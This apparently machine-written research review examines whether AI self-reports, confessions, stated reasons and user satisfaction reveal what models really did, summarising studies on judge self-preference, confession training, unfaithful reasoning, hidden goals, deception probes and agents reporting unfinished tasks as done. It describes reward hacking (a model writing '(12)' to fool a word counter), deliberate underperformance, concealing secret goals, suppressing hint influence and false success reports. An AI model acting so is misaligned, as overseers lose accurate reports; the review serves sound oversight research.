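Many studies have reported self-preference, the tendency of an LLM judge to choose its own output over another model's. Some of these choices may not reflect a preference. A judge that could not solve a problem may also be unable to tell which of two answers is better, and will then sometimes choose its own wrong answer by accident.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested whether judges favour their own answers by taking questions that a judge had answered badly and replacing its answer with an equally bad one from another model. A judge that votes for the other model's bad answer just as often as its own is not showing favouritism. They reran the designs of four earlier studies with this control and attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty. The abstract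 gives the same figure for a different quantity, so the exact number may not be reliable. However, the results for individual models show large reductions in self-preference, and half of the experiments lost statistical significance.

On a test of general helpfulness, the remaining preference grew with model size. Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) showed no excess preference for their own bad answers. The excess was 4.9 percentage points for the 7-billion model, 9.2 for the 14-billion and 11.9 for the 32-billion. These are small, old models, but the trend is a reason not to assume that larger ones are free of the problem.

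This control does not rule out self-attribution bias. Khullar and colleagues compared a model's ratings of the same work in different formats, so any difficulty in judging the work also affected the baseline.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed another possible cause of self-preference, judges' liking for their own writing style, by having ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 and then judge one another's selections. With the source hidden, self-preference disappeared after the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks. But when the researchers labelled selections of matched quality, those labelled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9 out of 7 and those labelled as another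 model's about 4.5, regardless of which model had made them.

This conflicts less than it appears to with the finding that the words "you wrote this" hardly matter. A shift of 0.4 on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7% of the range, and the labels in Khullar and colleagues' experiment usually moved scores by up to 5%. Judging story ingredients is also more subjective than judging a security hole.

Some models score their own work lower than other models do. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five models explain the payment risks posed by different kinds of merchant, then score all five sets of explanations out of ten. GPT-5.1 scored its own work 0.33 points lower than the average score the other models gave it, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored its own 0.31 lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own work 0.77 higher, and Grok 4 scored its own 0.71 higher. Hiding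 which model wrote each explanation reduced these differences by about a quarter without reversing any.

Twenty-six payment specialists then scored the same explanations, and the two harsh models' scores came closest to theirs. These two models may therefore have been accurate, and seemed too self-critical only because the other judges were generous. The comparison can't fully separate a model's harshness towards its own work from harshness in general, and it covers a single narrow task.

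Even an unbiased model can misjudge its work if it can't see the relevant evidence. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) reports a preliminary experiment in which an agent repeatedly changed a piece of work while a simulation it could not see measured how users responded. The agent called its change an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56% of them the measured result stayed the same or got worse. A strong LLM judge that read the whole work and every change also did badly. Of the changes it accepted, 44% had made things worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On a second task, where the work contained everything needed to check success, the judge's false acceptances fell to zero.

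The experiment was a small pilot, but its comparison of the two tasks is useful. Better self-criticism should help when the evidence of a fault is in the work itself, as with a wrong calculation or a patch that fails its tests. When success depends on how people respond to the result, those people have evidence that a review of the transcript can't provide.

### How confessions work

Ordinary training can teach a model to make claims it can't support. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) gives a way to check beforehand whether a reward will do this, although the experiments used only small open models on a synthetic task, code and grade-school maths. OpenAI's method has the model write a confession after its answer. A grader rewards the answer in the usual way, and a separate judge rewards the confession for honesty alone. In the confession, the model has to give reasons for its verdict on each objective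 and note any uncertainties or judgment calls. The confession doesn't change the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated keeps what it earned by cheating and can earn more by admitting it.

A model that can fool the grader of its work might also fool the judge of its confession. Barak and colleagues accept this, but argue that honesty may still be the easiest way to earn the confession judge's reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so training on the grader's reward favours the trick. Suppose a false denial would then fool the confession judge half the time. If the model can show how it cheated, and the judge accepts such an admission more than half the time, admitting the trick earns more reward from the judge on average.

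A model does better by admitting a fault than by denying it when *a* > *d*, where *a* is the chance that the judge accepts a true admission and *d* is the chance that it accepts a false denial. Barak and colleagues expect *a* to be high because checking one fault that the model has pointed out is easier than searching an answer for every possible fault. The argument is weakest when a fault is so well hidden that the judge would accept almost any denial, because *a* exceeds *d* only if the judge also accepts true admissions nearly every time.

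OpenAI tested the idea by using the same weak judge for both rewards. The tasks set a word count for each sentence. In one, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to exploit this by writing "(12)" after a sentence whatever its real length. As training went on, the judge got worse at noticing answers that broke the rule, but the model's confessions got better, and it eventually admitted nearly all of these failures. In one confession, the model reported that it had tried to alternate the counts and had labelled the sentences, but that the first did not appear to have 12 words.

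For a later training run, Barak and colleagues used unfamiliar tests, each designed around one kind of bad behaviour, to compare the model's confessions before and after training. When the model had behaved well, training changed little, because the model seldom accused itself falsely even before training. When it had behaved badly, the trained model more often said outright that it had failed an objective and less often said it was unsure. The exception was a test of deliberate underperformance, where the prompt warned that a score above 50% would prevent the model's deployment. On that test, the trained model more often admitted submitting wrong answers without saying that it had done so to stay below the limit.

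Confessions also fail more often when the model was confused than when it misbehaved on purpose, because a model can't disclose a mistake it hasn't detected. An airline assistant that misunderstood a customer's request for a morning flight could honestly report that it had met every objective. The customer's complaint would then contain information that even an honest confession lacks.

Because a confession follows a fixed form, it can also miss a problem that no item on the form covers but that a monitor might find by reading the model's written reasoning.

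A model confesses in the same conversation where it did the work, so it can draw on its unspoken reasoning. But Khullar and colleagues' results on self-attribution suggest that judging the work in that conversation also makes the model more lenient. Eliciting confessions about the same work in both the original conversation and a new one would show which effect is larger.

### Does the training make models more honest?

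An Anthropic researcher whose group has done similar work doubts that OpenAI's gains came from greater honesty. The model already confessed fairly well before training, and OpenAI's team found no deliberate omissions in its mistaken confessions before or after training. Training may only have made the reports more thorough. More thorough reports would still be useful to an overseer, but they would give less assurance about a model that had something to hide.

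OpenAI's researchers answer that more honesty can't be ruled out, and point to the word-count experiment, where the model had learned to deceive a grader without being told to. That experiment lacked a comparison run in which the model learned the same trick without being trained to confess. The OpenAI researchers think confessions would not have improved in such a run, while the Anthropic researcher thinks they might have improved anyway.

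Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tested honesty under stronger pressure. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. The model answered wrongly in half of them, but always told the truth when the user asked whether its answer was correct. The researchers then gave the model longer tasks with a second goal, such as booking only one airline's flights despite the cost, and told it to keep that goal confidential.

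Before training, the model always denied having a secret goal when asked directly. After training, it nearly always admitted having one, and it falsely admitted one in at most 1% of the cases where it had none. In follow-up questioning, it revealed 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task.

The result is impressive for such a small dataset, but the secret goal was written in the model's instructions. The model only had to disclose text it could read, which is much easier than noticing an error it had overlooked. It disclosed the goal whether or not it had achieved it. Training did not make the model less likely to carry out the secret goal, and questions about whether it had done harm worked less well than questions about hidden objectives.

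The form of the training seems to matter. According to the same Anthropic researcher, the benefit almost disappears if the model practises the honest follow-up without also learning to give the wrong first answers. The untrained model already told the truth in those follow-ups, so this training had no lying to correct. In Anthropic's experiments, training models in situations where they would otherwise have lied raised average honesty from 27% to 52% across five unfamiliar tests.

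A specially marked section of the reply reserved for honest statements worked less well in those experiments. Models lied there about the same things they lied about elsewhere, and the section did no better than general honesty training. *Split Personality Training* (2026) separates doing the work from reporting on it more completely. It trains a small set of added weights to report honestly and keeps them off while the main model works, so the training cannot change how the main model behaves.

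### Reports that nobody demands

In all of these experiments, someone asked the model a question. Another group of researchers gave large reasoning models tools for reporting their own misbehaviour to an AI or human monitor, and tested whether the models would use them. The misbehaviour included following a planted hint, using an apparently leaked answer, and letting a remembered detail such as the user's age shape a recommendation. The researchers instructed the models to report any misbehaviour in their reasoning. GPT-5 then read each session and decided whether it warranted a report.

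When reporting brought no reward or penalty, the models made about 16% as many reports as were warranted. Requiring them to use at least one tool raised this to 87%, and making their evaluation depend on reporting raised it to 147%. A figure above 100% means that some reports were unnecessary, so these percentages are not the share of misbehaviour that the models disclosed. The additional reports concerned minor cases. No model in any of these conditions reported a case that GPT-5 had rated as severe.

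The models also chose the AI monitor more often than the human one, and when the options included junior, senior and lead human monitors, they never chose the lead. The tasks were artificial and another language model set the standard of severity, so the rates may differ in ordinary use. But rewarding reporting increased false alarms without producing reports of the cases an overseer would most want to see.

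## Do models' explanations give the real causes of their behaviour?

A model can describe its actions correctly and still be wrong about why it took them. Suppose the airline customer asks the assistant why it chose the Friday evening flight. If it answers that the morning flights were full, but the log shows that it never searched for morning flights, it has misreported what it did. Now suppose it answers that the evening flight was cheaper, and the fares in the log match. The assistant may still have picked that flight because it came first in the search results. To find out, someone would have to rerun the request with the fares or the order changed.

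A false explanation is a lie only if it contradicts what the speaker believes. Someone who confabulates has no better account to give. In the terms that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) borrows from earlier work, a confabulation is plausible to readers but not faithful to the reasoning behind the behaviour, so careful reading alone will not expose it.

### Confabulation in people

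*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but none gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. In other experiments, outsiders who knew only the situation guessed much the same causes as the participants reported. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour as an onlooker would, by working out what could plausibly have caused it.

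Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, objected that the test was unfair because each participant saw only one arrangement, while the effect appeared only in comparisons between participants. The objection also applies to models to some extent, because a model answering one prompt has no access to the answer it would have given to a slightly different one.

Choice-blindness experiments avoid this problem by changing the outcome of a single person's choice. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants detected no more than 26% of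 the swaps. Some who missed the swap justified their supposed choice with details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

### Planting a hint in the prompt

Such experiments are easier to run on models, because researchers can repeat a question and change one detail. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and gave other reasons for choosing it. With these examples in the prompt, a model judged a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting "from outside the eighteen" to be implausible, saying that the phrase probably belonged to American football or golf. Without them, it described the phrase as ordinary football language. The researchers read 426 explanations for biased answers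 and found one that mentioned the bias.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with models trained to reason at length before answering. When a planted hint changed the answer, the hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning as something it had used 25% of the time, and in DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the test to 12 models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with hints pointing to a randomly selected wrong option. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor had given that answer and that the model had chosen it in a previous conversation. If the model switched to the hinted option, Young counted it as influenced and used an LLM judge to check whether it acknowledged the hint in its reasoning.

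The judge found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of the 10,276 influenced cases, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Models acknowledged an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorised access 79.4% of the time, but acknowledged the claim about their own previous answer only 35.5% of the time. An overseer is therefore more likely to learn about an influence that looks like rule-breaking than about social pressure.

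These rates depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double the earlier figure, and Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a broader standard for acknowledgement. The rates also depend on the grader. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 68.3% of influential hints according to the judge, but 98.9% according to a second method that began with keyword matching. It is also somewhat uncertain which hints were influential. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give different answers and explanations to the same input, so a single switched answer doesn't prove that the hint caused it.

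A user may see less than the judge did. A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who read only the answers would have missed most of them. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but the prompt asked the models only to select an option, so there was little reason for the answers to describe what influenced the choice.

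### Adding 36 and 59

In hint experiments, researchers infer the cause from a change in the answer. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compared an explanation with the computation itself. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered that 36 plus 59 is 95. When asked how it got the answer, it said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens.

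The researchers traced the calculation using a substitute network whose parts are easier to interpret, then altered those parts in the original model to check their role. They found two main parallel paths. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95, without the model carrying a 1 as it had described.

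The model's explanation described a correct way to add the numbers, but not the way the model had added them. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from human explanations and learned to do it separately. If so, the explanation was a confabulation, and there is no reason to suspect a lie. They caution that their research method gives a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. A user would have had no reason to object, since both the answer and the method described were correct.

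### Causes that nobody planted

Researchers who plant a hint in a prompt know what to look for, but in ordinary conversations they don't. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) started from real user prompts and looked for unexpected behaviour. An investigating model then edited each prompt to find out which details affected that behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). It wrongly said that randomNum(10, 2) returned values from 2 to 9, when the range was 2 to 11. The parameter names led to this mistake, which appeared in 26 of 30 responses to the original prompt but in only one of 30 after the investigator renamed them "a" and "b".

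The researchers also showed models their own answers to prompts containing a hint and asked whether removing the hint would have changed the answer. Qwen3-8B almost always answered yes, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B almost always answered no. Because the hint had mattered in exactly half the cases, neither did much better than guessing. Claude Opus 4.8 did better when given only the transcript. When the hint was a user's opinion about a moral dispute, Opus identified 67% of the cases in which the hint had changed Qwen3-8B's answer, with a false-alarm rate of 12%.

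Before training, the small model's figures on the same cases were both 100%, because it always said yes. Training on the results of thousands of prompt edits lowered them to 82% and 9%, both slightly better than Opus's. This improvement doesn't necessarily mean that the model learned to introspect. In a separate test, two small models each learned to predict how prompt edits would affect themselves and the other model. After the same training, neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it.

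Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable result by asking whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's next decision. They gave 18 models short descriptions of people and situations, and asked for decisions such as whether a patient had heart disease. Other models then predicted each model's decision on a similar case, with and without its explanation of the first decision. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

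gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If observers predicted correctly 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the gain would be one third, because errors would fall from 30% to 20%. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so their explanations were informative on average. But between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led every observer to the wrong prediction.

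In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight into four men or swerve into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. The principle was a plausible reason for the first choice, but the second choice contradicted it. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) likewise found that models' stated reasons left out factors that had changed their decisions and stressed others that had little influence.

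Models' own explanations also scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. The result is suggestive, but a model's explanation and its next decision come from the same network, so both could reflect the same preferences even if the explanation doesn't describe how the model reached its first decision.

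### Models' predictions about their own habits

When someone challenges a model's motives, it may answer with a general claim such as "I wouldn't agree just to please you". *Strangers to Themselves* tested whether such claims describe the particular model that makes them. It covered 12 model configurations and nine behavioural tests, including tests of sycophancy, lying under pressure and exploiting flaws in a scoring system. In the sycophancy test, the researchers measured how often each model abandoned a correct answer under pushback in different school and university subjects, then had the model predict those rates. A correlation of 1 between the predicted and measured rates would mean that the predictions tracked the differences between subjects perfectly, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they didn't track them at all.

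| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's estimate of its own rate, from a description | +0.04 |
| Its estimate for capable AI agents in general, from a description | +0.16 |
| Its choice of which of two situations would produce more of the behaviour | +0.22 |
| Its estimate of its own rate, after seeing the exact test questions | +0.24 |
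| Its estimate for AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | +0.28 |
| Other models' estimates of their own rates, after seeing the questions | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

Paired comparisons probably did better than direct self-report partly because a model did not have to state an incriminating rate. Seeing the questions also helped, but asking a model about itself worked no better than asking it about AI agents in general. On some tests, all the models behaved alike, so there was little to discover about any one of them. But even on the three tests where models differed most, direct self-report had correlations of only −0.11 to +0.08.

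The models' direct estimates of their own harmful behaviour were also too low, averaging 19 percentage points below the measured rates, and 42 points below on a test of willingness to misuse tools. In an analysis added after the main results were known, estimates of harmful behaviour were 15 points lower when models were asked about themselves than when they were asked about AI agents in general. Larger models were not clearly more accurate about themselves, though the study's margin of error does not rule out a small improvement.

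This resembles what Nisbett and Wilson found in people. The answers appear to come from a general theory of how AI assistants behave, adjusted favourably when the model is describing itself. "I would not do that" is therefore weak evidence about the model. An overseer who asks what a typical assistant would do gets a forecast that is at least as good and less biased in the model's favour.

### Evidence of some self-knowledge

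Models do have some usable information about themselves. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim research report, tested for this without asking models to describe anything. In its Delegate Game, a model tries to maximise its team's correct answers by either answering each question or passing it to a teammate whose ability it has seen demonstrated. A model that can tell when it is likely to be wrong should hand over those questions and answer the rest.

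Eight of 11 models improved their accuracy this way on multiple-choice science questions, but only two did on short factual questions. Some models delegated too often or too rarely, which hid part of their ability. On a measure that allowed for this, delegating was linked to not knowing the answer for most models, but the strongest correlation was 0.32. Part of that correlation may have come from visible clues such as question length.

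A second game tested whether models could anticipate their own answers. The researchers told a model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing the answer, and asked it to choose differently. Several recent models avoided their old answer more often than when the researchers said that answer had been lost. However, the researchers suggest that most of these models may have used another strategy, such as choosing more randomly.

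In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Anthropic researchers recorded the pattern of internal activity that a concept, such as text in capital letters, produces in a model. They then inserted that pattern into the model during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. It sometimes reported the injection before the concept had affected its text, so in those cases it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words.

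Another experiment in that work resembles choice blindness. The researchers put an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether the word was intentional. The model usually called it an accident. When they had also inserted the word's pattern into the model's earlier activity, it more often said the word was intentional and could invent a reason for it. This suggests that the model's answers depended on its internal state, and that tampering with that state could make it confabulate.

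*Latent Introspection* (2026) reproduced the detection result in an openly available model. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect the injections but argues that they may only be sensitive to irregular activity, without representing their own states. It also cites critics who found that models often detected something odd and then guessed a common concept. Even if the strongest interpretation is right, detecting an artificial disturbance is very different from identifying why one flight seemed better than another.

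Training can get models to describe more of their own behaviour. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, made hundreds of copies of a model and trained a known habit into each, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained one small set of added weights, the adapter, to make every copy describe its own habit. When they attached the adapter to copies with habits it had not been trained on, those copies often described their habits too.

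The adapter's main test used 56 models that other researchers had trained to conceal a worrying behaviour. An investigating agent with the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool, though it could make ten guesses per model. In a model trained to exploit the biases of its grading system, the adapter brought out 16 of 52 known behaviours, compared with two without it. The model had picked up one of the 16 by generalising from its training, without being taught it directly. It still never disclosed the goal that connected the behaviours, which was to score well with the grader, so its explanation of any one of them would have left out the most important part.

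Shenoy and colleagues report many false positives, in which a model claims to have a habit from the adapter's training that it doesn't actually have. They do not claim that the method produces introspection in the strict sense. Training a model to report its own behaviour can also change that behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, models trained on records of their own behaviour partly described how they had behaved before the training. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that a small model's explanations did keep up with its changing behaviour, as long as at least about 70% of the training labels matched what the model currently did.

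### When statements and internal states disagree

Researchers sometimes compare a model's statements with the output of a probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from the model's internal activity. If the model asserts something the probe classifies as false, the model may seem to be lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) tested that interpretation in *Cognitive Dissonance* on two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They trained probes to judge whether answers were correct and compared the probes' outputs with the probabilities the models gave to the same answers.

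The probes were more accurate than the models' answers. For GPT-J, the gap was less than one percentage point on one set of questions and more than 20 on another. But in most disagreements, the model, the probe or both were uncertain. Suppose a model gives 90% probability to a wrong answer and the probe gives 55% to the right one. The probe is right, but this doesn't show that the model firmly represented the truth and gave a different answer. Showing that would require a case where both were confident and the probe was right. Such cases were common on only one of the three sets of questions, and the probes also made many errors on that set.

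Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, meaning their confidence was closer to how often they were right. The probes had learned from many labelled examples, while the models had answered without any. After GPT2-XL was also trained on correct answers, its own answers beat the probe on two of the three sets of questions.

These models are now very old, and newer probes are better at finding real deception. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report a probe that can distinguish a knowingly false denial of a hidden goal from the same denial made honestly. Each probe still needs to be checked, because *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found signs that some respond to whether a statement is correct, or whether it suits the role the model is playing, rather than to an intention to deceive.

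### When a user disputes the reason

Suppose the airline customer rejects the assistant's explanation and says the assistant chose the evening flight only because it was first on the list. She knows what she wanted and may know that price didn't matter to her, but she can't observe what caused the choice, so her account is a hypothesis about the cause. The assistant's explanation is also a hypothesis, and there is no special reason to defer to it, because an outside model could judge the effect of a hint better than the models that had received it.

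The factual part of a stated reason is the easiest to check. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small models to choose between candidates with short profiles and say what was missing from one they had rejected. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the supposedly missing fact was in the profile. A user who points out such an error is right, whatever caused the model's choice. Looking at the code can likewise settle many disputes over technical explanations in coding reports.

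When a model gave a missing fact as the reason for its choice, and the fact really was missing, Rastogi tested the reason by supplying the fact. One model said it rejected a film because the film's profile didn't mention the director's death. It switched to that film after Rastogi added a sentence about the death, but kept its original choice after he added an irrelevant sentence. Overall, supplying the missing fact changed choices more than irrelevant text did in one group of three models, but a second group showed no clear effect.

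The same approach would work for the flight. An overseer could repeat the request with equal fares, and again with the list reversed, running each version many times because a single different answer may be due to chance. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of fully investigating one behaviour at about $1 to $2. Investigating tasks that change live systems would cost more, because someone would first have to reconstruct the conditions under which the agent acted.

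Asking the model to reconsider its explanation is a poor substitute for testing the cause. If it now agrees that the order of the list determined its answer, it has given another explanation but no new evidence. Qi (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, found that in two open models, readiness to accept contrary evidence about health claims was associated with measures of internal uncertainty. A retraction may therefore mean only that the model was unsure.

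A dispute about reasons is also weak evidence that the task failed, since a model can do a task correctly and explain it badly, as Claude did with its sum. Such a dispute deserves more attention when the same model makes many similar decisions. Someone who accepted GPT-5.2's principle against active measures as the explanation for its choices would have had no reason to check whether the sex of the people in the road was affecting them.

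## Does a satisfied user mean a successful task?

Since a model's reports and explanations can both be wrong, an overseer might turn to the user's account. The simplest form of that account is a satisfaction rating. Companies already rely on such ratings indirectly. Before releasing a new customer-service agent, they often have one language model play the customers and another grade the conversations, and they trust the grader if its scores match human satisfaction. Matching satisfaction is a good test of the grader only if satisfied customers have usually got what they asked for. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tested whether satisfied customers had got what they asked for.

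### Satisfying conversations that failed

The three Amazon researchers built 25 agents from models by six providers, running most models at two temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customers in retail and airline tasks from tau2-bench, producing about 3,700 conversations. The benchmark's check determined which conversations succeeded. In retail tasks, a language model also graded part of the result, but this changed the outcome in under 5% of the runs where it applied.

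The human ratings covered a different set of conversations. Three annotators from outside the project read 150 transcripts, which showed only what the customer would have seen, and rated each from 1 to 7 on satisfaction and four other qualities. The transcripts came from 12 versions of one agent, also Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had deliberately weakened four of the versions, for example by stopping the conversation after six steps. The simulated customers had one of six personalities, including impatient, anxious and terse. The panel rated 40 conversations satisfying, which meant a score of at least 5.

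| Panel's satisfaction rating | Failed | Succeeded | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or higher | 23 | 17 | 57.5% |
| Below 5 | 63 | 47 | 57.3% |
| All conversations | 86 | 64 | 57.3% |

The satisfaction–success gap in this sample was therefore 57.5%. A gap this large could simply mean that the agents failed often, whatever the panel thought of them. The ratings were uninformative because the failure rate was the same whether or not the panel was satisfied, so learning the rating would have given an overseer no reason to change their estimate of the risk. An alarm triggered by ratings below 5 would have flagged 63 of the 86 failures and 47 of the 64 successes, so its sensitivity and false-alarm rate were both 73%.

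With only 40 satisfying conversations, the true gap could plausibly be from about 42% to 71%, so these counts alone can't rule out a modest benefit. The full range of ratings gives firmer evidence, and there a random success was rated above a random failure 44% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Ratings of respect, clarity, helpfulness and willingness to return did no better. All five ratings tended to rise and fall together, so the extra questions mostly measured the same general impression.

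In one conversation, a customer wanted all his pending T-shirt orders changed to a small purple polyester v-neck. The agent confirmed his identity, listed the options, and said both changes had gone through. The panel gave the conversation 5.5 out of 7, but one pending order had never changed, which a real customer might have discovered only when the parcel arrived.

The panel was not in a customer's position. The annotators were asked to rate how being served felt, and were warned that an agent can feel great without solving the problem. They were not asked to judge success, so their ratings are not mistaken judgments of it. They were also reading about a language model's order rather than their own. The sample was stratified to a chosen mix of domains and outcomes, so its 57% failure rate is not an estimate of how often such agents fail in use.

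The ratings also reflected quality to some extent. Three of the four crippled versions had the lowest average ratings of the 12. The fourth, which was stopped after six steps, completed none of its tasks but had the second-highest average, 4.64, because its replies seemed helpful until they stopped. Each average probably covers only about a dozen transcripts. Still, a company might spot some broken agents from their average ratings, even if a single rating gives no indication of whether that conversation failed.

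### Asking about the outcome

Bodhwani and colleagues also had language models grade the 25 agents' conversations in two roles. A model acting as an operations supervisor received the tool calls and the customer's goal, and scored the agent mainly on whether it had followed policy and resolved the task. Of the 1,460 conversations it accepted, 20.0% had failed, about half the base rate of 40.2%. A model acting as a shopper received only the visible messages and rated how the conversation felt. Of the conversations it rated as satisfying, 32.7% had failed.

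The researchers conclude that an evaluator's reliability depends on the evidence it can see. But the supervisor and the shopper also answered different questions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing the tool calls from the effect of being asked about the outcome. If a company showed its customers a full log and then asked how the chat felt, it might learn little about whether the task was done.

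The supervisor's 20.0% also isn't directly comparable to the panel's 57.5%, because the conversations were different. In the supervisor's role, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 63 of the panel's 150 transcripts, and 30 of those 63 (47.6%) had failed. That failure rate is lower than the base rate of 57.3%, but by a much smaller margin. The supervisor also gave the T-shirt conversation 7 out of 7, although it could see the tool calls.

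Satisfaction was of some use across the 25 agents, since the shopper's 32.7% is somewhat below the base rate. Averages again did better than single ratings. When two agents had success rates within ten percentage points of each other, the shopper's average ratings were higher for the worse agent about 30% of the time, and the supervisor's scores were higher for it 31% of the time. Asking about satisfaction therefore worked about as well as asking about the outcome for choosing between two similar agents, but neither method was reliable.

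### Ratings by people closer to the problem

*GAUGE* partly answers the objection about simulated customers with 50 maths tutoring conversations rated by people. They gave 31 of the conversations at least 8 out of 10, but the answer was wrong in 12 of those (38.7%). One problem asked how many passes 11 players make if each passes to every other player three times. The tutor worked out that one player makes 30 passes, which gives 330 in total, then congratulated the student on the answer 165. The conversation received 10 out of 10. Someone who needs a tutor would have difficulty noticing such a mistake.

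However, Bodhwani and colleagues compare the 38.7% with a 20% limit that they think a sound release check should meet, not with the error rate across all 50 conversations. That second kind of comparison revealed the problem with the panel's ratings. The tutoring result shows that high ratings often accompany wrong answers, but the ratings may still have carried some information.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* had 451 people play the customer in conversations with an agent running on GPT-5.2, following a written scenario, and then say whether it had completed their task. Participants said the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the benchmark's database check, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those that passed. They therefore reported a problem about as often when the check passed as when it failed, even though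 the survey asked about success directly.

The check itself causes some of the disagreement. It can reject a different resolution that would also have met the request, and earlier audits had found errors in the benchmark's tasks. It also counts correct refusals as successes, so a conversation can pass even though the customer didn't get what she wanted. When participants said that company policy had prevented the task and that the agent had explained this clearly, the conversation passed 81% of the time. The participants were also playing a role, so none of them later tried to travel and found that the ticket was wrong.

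Language models were poor substitutes for these people. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations, it gave higher ratings than the participants did for how human the agent seemed and for willingness to use it again, but slightly lower ratings for whether the agent had completed the task. A company that replaces real customers with simulated ones may therefore misjudge both satisfaction and success.

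People with relevant experience may also struggle to recognise bad technical advice. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) studied chatbot advice for people whose partners use phones, trackers or shared accounts to monitor or harass them. Experts reviewed 268 answers from four chatbots and found fault with 86%. Some answers recommended a VPN, which hides a user's internet address but does nothing about spyware already on the phone.

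In a separate survey, 114 people who had experienced such abuse read answers to other people's questions and rated how confident they would be in following the advice and how difficult that would be. Their ratings did not differ significantly between answers the experts considered perfect and answers with faults, but only 22 answers were perfect, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference. Participants gave Aimee, a chatbot designed for abuse survivors, the highest average score for confidence and the lowest for difficulty, though its lead over Claude and GPT-4o was not significant. Yet experts rated 74% of Aimee's answers unsafe, the highest share of the four chatbots.

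The participants' written comments contained information that their scores did not, so an overseer who kept only the scores would have lost the most useful part of these users' accounts. Participants mentioned fear of retaliation 72 times, and experts had often marked answers down for not warning about retaliation. One participant pointed out that getting her own phone plan would be hard while her spouse was paying the bills, and could start an argument about why she wanted one. Prakash and colleagues did not ask their experts whether advice was practical, because they think only people who have lived through such abuse can tell.

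### Developers who felt faster

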